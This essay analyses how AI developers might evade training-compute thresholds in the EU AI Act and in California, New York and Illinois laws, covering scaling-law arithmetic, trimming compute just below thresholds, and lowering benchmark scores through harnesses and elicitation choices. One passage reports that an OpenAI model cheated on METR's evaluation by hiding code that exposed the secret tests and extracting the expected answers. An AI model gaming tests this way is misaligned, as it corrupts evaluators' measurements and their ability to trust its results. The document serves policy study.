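# Evading Training-Compute Thresholds: Why It Is Hard and Which Routes Stay Open

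## What a training-compute threshold is and what counts as evading it

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer who uses more than that number to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting accidents. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such thresholds since 2024. The thresholds apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Legislators intended them to pick out the few models capable of contributing to large-scale harm without burdening other developers.

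Evading a threshold means getting a powerful model without the duties that apply above it. Defenders of the thresholds think this is hard. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model. How far that holds depends on exactly what the laws count and on what one considers evasion.

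### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, after the number format most AI chips use. FLOP measures a quantity of operations, not a speed. Nvidia's A100, a widely used training chip of the early 2020s, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s a year, and 10^26 would take about ten thousand. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

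A developer can also work out the figure from the design of the model, before renting a single chip. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six has a simple origin. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. That pass costs about twice as much as the first, hence four more. The word "active" matters for models known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller items, chiefly the work of relating tokens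 to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

Take Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the three states use. By the same formula, Meta could have kept a 405-billion-parameter model under the EU threshold only by training it on less than about 4.1 trillion tokens, almost three quarters less data than it used. Under the states' threshold, the limit would have been about 41 trillion tokens.

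There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler do not think the details are critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold every year. At that rate, a frontier developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months, and a measurement error of 10% or 20% only slightly changes the date when it crosses a threshold. Their view is reasonable for a developer that is quickly passing the threshold, but less so for one that intends to stop just below it, because a 10% error may determine whether its training run counts as over the threshold.

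### The lines, and the duties above them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act but are not binding, say that a provider may contest this presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it has added to the model. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

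The American laws instead use the threshold to define the models they cover. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Nearly identical definitions appear in New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's original act used a company's spending on compute rather than its revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California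 Makeover* (2026).

As of autumn 2026 the position is this:

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Enacted September 2025 |
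| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | In effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Disclosure statement from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended version dates from March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

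The United States also had a federal threshold, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to describe how they protected it from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists its threshold among those no longer in force. The three state laws still use the 10^26 figure.

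In Europe, a developer that keeps a general-purpose model under 10^25 FLOP avoids the duties in the table, but not the AI Act as a whole. It must still document the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission treats roughly 10^23 FLOP as the point where these duties begin. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but the Act withdraws that exemption from any model with systemic risk, so staying under 10^25 also preserves it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

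The gain from staying under the threshold looks smaller in the American states. A company that has already trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer whatever it trains next, so keeping the next model under the threshold exempts only that model. The California legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to continue what they were doing. Illinois may have given them more reason to care about the threshold than California did, because a yearly outside audit goes beyond their existing practice.

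### Why legislators chose compute

These laws use the number of operations as a first filter and don't treat a large number as a harm in itself. Heim and Koessler compare this to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and do a fuller study only if it does. They argue that compute should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of a model's capabilities should determine most of what its developer must then do. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

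A better proxy would have to match compute on some practical points, the first of which is timing. Developers allocate chips and money before a large run begins, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the run starts, to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold, and to keep tracking the total if it does not. California's definition of a frontier developer likewise covers anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" the necessary compute. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until there is a model. But a provider that can forecast its total well enough to notify the Commission can also forecast how much it would need to cut to stay under the threshold.

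Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and Heim and Koessler note that these companies could confirm a customer's compute use without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely.

The cost of compute also rises roughly in proportion to its amount, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without naming them. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a 10^25 run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. According to a statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, companies at the 10^26 level spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. For now, a start-up with modest funding could not afford either figure for 10^26. This protection weakens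 over time, because the amount of compute that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years.

California has in effect written these reasons into its procedure for revising the law. Each year, starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider how early a developer could know that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone besides the developer could verify it. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold by delegated act, without new legislation from Parliament and Council.

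### Progress, avoidance and concealment

A model may fall below the training-compute threshold yet do everything a covered model can do. This can happen in several ways, and calling them all "evasion" obscures the differences between them.

A capable model can escape a training-compute threshold through ordinary technical progress, avoidance or concealment. Technical progress lets developers get the same capability from less compute, and they adopt new methods because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". Avoidance means lawfully arranging development to keep the counted compute below a threshold without a matching loss of capability. Concealment means hiding or misreporting compute that the law does count. Tax lawyers use "avoidance" in much the same sense, and would call concealment evasion in the strict sense.

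A developer who stays under the threshold by training a smaller model, and accepts that the model will be weaker, is not evading the threshold. This weakens the law little or not at all, because the model it fails to cover is also less capable.

Progress and avoidance can look exactly alike. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its engineers find a way to clean the training data that produces an equally good model with a third less compute. The company goes ahead at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the line in all three states. This is progress if the company did it to save money, but avoidance if it would otherwise have put the saved compute into a stronger model and held back to escape an audit in Illinois. The data, chips and finished model are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the company would have done without the law. Any evidence of that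 is in internal budgets and emails, and even these often won't give a clear answer, because a manager can want both the cheaper run and the lighter paperwork.

A list of suspect techniques doesn't help much in identifying evasion either. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, names four ways for a developer to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller, already trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. Developers nowhere near a threshold routinely fine-tune models and spend more compute on answers.

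Concealment is easier to define because it depends on whether the operations took place and whether the law counts them. A provider that crosses the EU threshold and fails to notify the Commission has breached Article 52(1) of the AI Act, whatever its reasons, and the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine. But the laws differ over which operations count, and a developer that reads an unclear rule in its own favor without saying so falls somewhere between avoidance and concealment.

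Motive plays almost no part in the laws. The American definitions depend on a number, and the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold depends on the model's capabilities and reach. But motive matters when legislators choose a remedy. A tighter counting rule may stop a developer who is deliberately staying below the threshold, but it does nothing about a method that everyone has adopted because it is cheaper. To address that, legislators have to move the threshold or add a second test.

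Heim and Koessler claim that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent for a given architecture and training algorithm. They classify better algorithms as progress rather than circumvention. That usage is reasonable, but a regulator faced with a dangerous model trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP has the same problem whichever term applies.

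## Why less training compute gives a weaker model when the method is fixed

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds resist evasion because of what a developer loses by training with less. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For a given architecture (the way a model's parameters are arranged) and a given training algorithm, training compute determines the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.
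2. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable.
3. More capable models tend to pose more risk.
4. So a developer that cuts compute to get under a threshold ends up with a less capable and less risky model.

Heim and Koessler write that a developer "cannot simply decide to use less compute while maintaining the same level of capabilities". If a developer cuts compute to stay under a threshold, how much worse its model gets depends heavily on the size of the cut.

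### How loss falls with compute

Researchers estimate the effect of compute by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula to the results. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a larger model called Chinchilla. Four years later *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes their approach as widely used. The formula is

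L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in C = 6ND. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size and shrinks as N grows, while B/D^β is the penalty for limited training and shrinks as D grows. A developer can therefore reduce only L − E, which is called the reducible loss.

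Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, before rounding, give

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors of the original paper has confirmed this. The constants had looked suspicious for another reason: they implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula agrees with the figure of 20:

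L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

To see how loss depends on compute alone, suppose the developer always divides its compute between size and data in the best way. With C fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less data. The larger model lowers the size term by α% of itself, and the lost data raises the data term by β% of itself. At the best balance these two changes cancel out:

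αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best N and D for any budget. N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the formula and both penalty terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E = K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant. The exponent γ is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. A usable rough figure is 0.15.

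### A tenfold cut and a 10% cut

Suppose a developer has planned a run of 10^26 FLOP and wants to get under the EU's threshold of 10^25. It has to cut compute tenfold, which raises the model's reducible loss by a factor of 10^γ. The loss rises by 41% if γ is 0.15, by 43% with the original constants and by 51% with the corrected ones.

Suppose the developer has planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to get under the American threshold. Cutting the run by 10%, to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, is enough. This multiplies the reducible loss by (1/0.9)^γ, an increase of 1.6% with the original constants and 1.9% with the corrected ones.

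| Cut in training compute | Rise in reducible loss, original constants | Rise in reducible loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 11% | 13% |
| 90% (tenfold) | 43% | 51% |
| 99% (hundredfold) | 104% | 127% |

Percentages of reducible loss are hard to picture, so it helps to translate them into time. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut puts a developer about twenty months behind where it would have been, and a 10% cut about four weeks behind.

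Test scores give another rough sense of what a difference in loss means. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. By the corrected formula, Gopher's reducible loss is about 16% higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. If scores moved in proportion to reducible loss, which they often don't, a 10% cut in compute would lower the score by less than one point and a tenfold cut would lower it by around twenty.

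All of these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute in advance, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of the American threshold. The two sets of constants give increasingly different results as the budget grows. At 10^26 FLOP, the optimum is about 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens with the original constants, and about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens with the corrected ones. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, warn that the equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the result.

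The Chinchilla formula may have the wrong shape. *Skaling* (2026) tests it against a rival formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the two formulas predict distant runs about equally well when fitted to the full grid of model and data sizes, but when fitted to only an L-shaped part of that grid, the Chinchilla formula's error is about six times the rival's. So the difference between 43% and 51% deserves little weight. The contrast between a small cut and a large one is much more reliable, because it holds for any curve that falls this slowly.

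### Stopping just below the line

Heim and Koessler's argument therefore gives a developer good reason to avoid a tenfold cut in compute, but very little reason to avoid a 10% cut. A small cut is also easy to make, because the developer can train the same model on a tenth less data. By the corrected formula, this raises reducible loss by 1.9%, the same as rebalancing size and data. It is best to decide on the cut before the run starts, because Hoffmann and colleagues got the lowest final loss when they matched the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each batch of data changes the model) to the number of tokens. But developers at this scale plan their runs in advance anyway.

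A small cut is enough only for developers whose planned compute is already close to the threshold. One that wants to train at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to give up four fifths of its compute to get under the American line, and its reducible loss would rise by about 30%. The disadvantage of staying under the line also grows each year. Suppose two developers start at the threshold, and one stays there while the other increases its compute fourfold each year. If neither changes its methods, the first developer's reducible loss will be about a quarter higher than its rival's after one year and more than half higher after two. A company competing at the frontier could delay crossing the line this way for a few months, but not much longer.

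Smaller companies, by contrast, may never have planned to go far beyond the threshold, and Europe could soon have many of them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Some of those models will presumably have planned totals only a little above 10^25, so a modest trim would keep them below the threshold. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That would remove these companies' incentive to trim, but companies planning runs near 10^26 would then have the same incentive. In the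 American states, trimming mainly helps a company that has never crossed the threshold, because one that has crossed it remains a frontier developer.

If developers were doing this, there should be more models than expected just under the thresholds and fewer just over them. Economists who study tax thresholds call this pattern "bunching". No published study appears to have found it at either compute threshold.

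That is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because the data would be unlikely to show it. Detecting a 10% cut in compute requires knowing each model's compute to within a few per cent, and many developers don't publish enough to calculate it. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database, had to estimate the compute of several models when it compiled a list of those above 10^25 FLOP. Its projections of future numbers include only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate. The laws are also new, so few models that developers had a reason to keep below a threshold have had time to appear in a database.

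Epoch AI names Yi Lightning, from a Chinese developer, and Meta's Llama-3 70B as models that fall just under the EU line. But any spread of model sizes will put some models there by chance, and Meta went far over the line with Llama 3.1-405B, which a company trying to stay under it would be unlikely to do.

### Developers choose their methods

Much of the argument depends on the first premise's condition that the architecture and algorithm stay the same. Under that condition, the premise nearly restates the scaling law. In practice, a developer can choose a different method for its next model.

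With a fixed architecture, compute sets the lowest loss that a developer can reach, but a developer that divides its compute badly between model size and training data will do worse. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. By the corrected formula, DeepMind could have reached the same loss with about half the compute by training a smaller model on more tokens.

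More recent large models have much less of this slack. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, more than the formula recommends, but rebalancing it would have saved only about 6% of its compute. That might get a model under a threshold if it was already very close. Rebalancing would also make the model larger and therefore more expensive to run, which the formula doesn't account for.

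Heim and Koessler's wording also leaves out training data. The constants in a scaling law are fitted to a particular collection of text, and better text changes them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites several studies in which researchers trained with less compute after removing duplicates or pruning low-value examples. A developer can do this without changing its architecture or algorithm.

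Some methods change the relationship between training compute and capability. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it by using more compute on each answer.

The premise is true, but it rules out only one way of evading a threshold, which is using the same method with much less compute. A developer that wants a strong model below the threshold still has to find, buy or copy a better method, whereas one that wants a lower benchmark score has easier options. Whether a developer can find a better method depends partly on how hard it has already looked.

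### What a threshold adds to the price of compute

Developers have spent years looking hard for methods that need less compute, because compute is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from spring 2024, uses this to argue against compute thresholds. It contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law, which regulates banks more heavily if they hold more capital. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to accept the extra rules. Compute is a cost, which companies like to reduce, so a threshold gives them what the article calls "yet another incentive" to use less.

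The article is right about the direction of the incentive, but how much the threshold adds to it also matters. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP is $70 million in chip time, so a method that saves 10% of that is worth about $7 million to the developer even without a law. If the method costs $3 million in engineers' time, the developer will adopt it with or without the threshold. If it costs $9 million, the developer normally won't adopt it. The threshold changes that decision only if the saving brings the run below the threshold and avoiding the duties is worth more to the developer than the $2 million shortfall.

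Using less compute saves a developer money at any scale, but it brings a legal benefit only if it takes the model below the threshold. For a developer at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 10% saving brings no legal benefit. For one just above the threshold, the benefit could be considerable, especially if the developer faces its first outside audit in Illinois or is a small European provider with no safety team.

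Companies want more capability per dollar, but the article also doesn't mention that this differs from wanting to use less compute in total. When a frontier developer finds a way to halve the compute a model needs, it can spend the saving on a stronger model, and the growth in the largest training runs suggests that this is what usually happens. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, notes that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. A threshold gives a developer near the line a reason to keep its total down and settle for the same capability with less compute. Legislators should worry about this change in behaviour, which the ordinary price of compute doesn't produce.

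The cost incentive therefore both supports and weakens Heim and Koessler's case. It supports their case because a developer that has already adopted every worthwhile saving could evade a new law only with methods that were previously too expensive or troublesome. But it also means that the capability available below the threshold will rise every year, even if nobody is trying to evade the law.

### From loss to risk

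The other two premises connect loss to capability and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler don't claim that either connection is tight. They mention tasks on which models got worse with scale, at least for a while, and others on which ability seemed to jump. Some of the jumps may come from how ability is measured, because a maths answer is either right or wrong, and a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score rises. If a small cut in compute left a model just short of a jump, the model could lose more capability than the formula suggests. A developer can't easily predict that, so it probably has little influence on the decision.

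Risk depends on many things besides capability, including who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "even further removed from risk than model capabilities" and concludes that regulators should not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Hooker goes further and thinks that thresholds as governments have designed them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She argues that scaling laws have proved reliable only for predicting loss. Predictions of what a model will be able to do are often inconsistent, and many of the published laws are based on fewer than a hundred models. She allows that some skills, such as code generation, scale predictably. But a legislator who sets a threshold at 10^26 needs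 to know which dangerous abilities appear around that level, and nobody knows this. She adds that none of the governments that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 explained why it chose that number.

Hooker's most striking evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is limited because Hooker compares parameters, while the laws are based on operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less, as Chinchilla and Gopher did. The leaderboard does show that models of the same size improved very quickly, but some of that improvement may have come from longer training, which would count toward the threshold.

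Hooker's point about specialised models is harder to answer. Code and biology models typically need less compute than general language models. A developer that cares about one dangerous skill might accept a large loss of general ability and still keep that skill, so cutting compute would not make the model much safer. President Biden's order tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker noticed that a developer could avoid this threshold without reducing compute by keeping such data below half of the total. The general-purpose thresholds now in force were not written for such narrow models.

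Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They propose that the cruder a measure used as a first filter is, the less burdensome and less final the duties that depend on it should be. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Both sides regard compute as a crude measure of risk, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the European Commission also considers compute an imperfect measure, though the most suitable one at present. Others have since repeated Hooker's objection. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that the EU's thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk", and Ansari considers it problematic to assume that a compute threshold separates more dangerous models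 from less dangerous ones.

Heim and Koessler's reply works well against the charge that thresholds catch harmless models. If a harmless model is above the threshold, testing can clear it. But if a dangerous model is below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so nothing later in the process will correct the mistake. Evasion always produces this second kind of mistake. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it learns what the model can do.

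Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would score each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and so rises as people get richer. A moving threshold would be harder to stop just short of, because a developer could not know the year's cut-off while planning its training run. But an honest developer could not know before training whether the duties would apply to it either, and that early certainty was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

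## Why benchmark scores are easier to lower than training compute

Hooker's index would need other measures alongside compute, and the obvious one is a test of what a model can do. Such a test is closer to what legislators worry about than a count of operations is. Heim and Koessler agree, but they think test results would make a poor legal threshold. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) and escape regulation "without substantially impacting the model's capabilities".

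Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, so a developer cannot lower it once the model is trained. A benchmark score, by contrast, depends on test conditions that someone chooses. Changing those conditions changes the score without changing the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters).

A developer can also lower a benchmark score without lying. If it tests a model without tools and with little computing time per question, it can report the low result accurately. But a developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations for training and reports 9 × 10^25 has made a false statement, and the cloud company that rented it the chips may have records to prove it.

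### What a score depends on

One way a developer can get a lower score is to run several benchmarks and report the lowest result. Heim and Koessler note that researchers often have several competing tests for similar abilities, and that companies may pick which ones to run. Their example is mathematics, where GSM8K consists of school word problems, MGSM of such problems translated into other languages, and MATH of competition problems. A model that is good at arithmetic but poor at Swahili will score lower on MGSM than on GSM8K.

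Access to tools also affects benchmark scores. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter show that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. They also describe how Anthropic's Claude Code turns an ordinary Claude model into a far better coding assistant by connecting it to outside tools and databases. Neither gain required more training compute. A tester who leaves out the tools therefore measures a weaker system than the one customers will use.

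Benchmark scores also depend on inference compute, the operations a model performs to produce its answers. Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before replying, and a tester who chooses a low setting will usually get a lower score.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools and thinking time. Heim and Koessler cite research in which slight changes to a prompt greatly changed the output. They think a thorough evaluation should also fine-tune the model before testing it, which changes the weights, but only in the copy being tested. Safeguards can also lower a model's score, because a model that refuses questions about explosives will do badly on a chemistry test that includes them.

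A model's score also depends on what the marker counts as a failure. The marker has to decide, for example, whether to give credit when a model solves a problem once in ten attempts or finds the answer by breaking the rules of the test.

A low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. A model that passes a hard test fairly can do what the test asks, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested poorly. Heim and Koessler therefore expect evaluations to miss abilities quite often. They also cite research showing that models can score low on a test while keeping the ability it is meant to measure.

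### One model, two harnesses

On its launch day in September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers between moves.

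ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

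| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the Provider Adapter it hardly changes. Because the effect of effort depends on the harness, a tester can't correct for a weak set-up by adding a fixed number of points. In the Standard harness, turning reasoning off also gives a higher score than low effort, which few people would have predicted. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on the 62.7% run.

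Two months earlier, OpenAI had investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored so poorly on these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

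ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make the comparison fair, and OpenAI had every reason to want a higher score, so neither was evading anything. The results show that scores are sensitive to test conditions. They also suggest that a developer that wanted a low score could get one simply by keeping the plain harness and defending that choice as fair, without changing the model or saying anything untrue.

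Readers also find it hard to notice when test conditions differ. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. A regulator reading a provider's table of scores could make the same mistake and overestimate or underestimate a model's capability.

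### Three time horizons for one model

In a second case from 2026, the result depended on how the marker treated failures. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On some tasks it hid code in its draft answers that revealed what the secret tests contained, and on another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. METR then had three ways to treat these attempts:

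| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row is wide because METR had no data on several of the long tasks once it excluded the cheating. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

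Suppose a law applied to models with a time horizon above 50 hours. It would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring rule, but it would under either alternative. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the scoring rule into the law in advance, and METR's rule did predate its test of this model. But somebody would still have to detect the cheating, and METR thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

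Like ARC-AGI-3, this is an example of sensitivity, not evasion, since METR was not trying to get a low figure and published all three figures. To judge the model's capability, METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

If the law specified every test condition, including the harness, the thinking time and the marking, developers would have less room to choose. But the law would then be tied to one test, and tests go out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in one summer, so a threshold that separated the strongest models from the rest in July would have needed changing by September.

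### Who would want a low score

Developers usually want high scores. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Heim and Koessler mention that the lack of standard test conditions makes it particularly easy to inflate results, and commercial pressure encourages this. If a law relied on a benchmark that customers also read, a developer that lowered its score would look worse to them. This would protect the law only partly, because a developer could advertise the result from one harness and give the regulator a lower result from another, and both could be accurate.

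A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities doesn't hurt the developer's sales, because hardly anyone buys a chatbot for its ability to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. A low score may even help by making the model look safe and reducing the safeguards the developer has to build. Regulators also care most about these tests.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because companies pay for models that can find flaws in software. In its launch post, OpenAI claims state-of-the-art performance in cybersecurity and a score of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. A developer that sells this ability can't easily tell a regulator that its model lacks it. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to make their models look weak on biological and chemical weapons, where an ability can be very dangerous and have almost no market.

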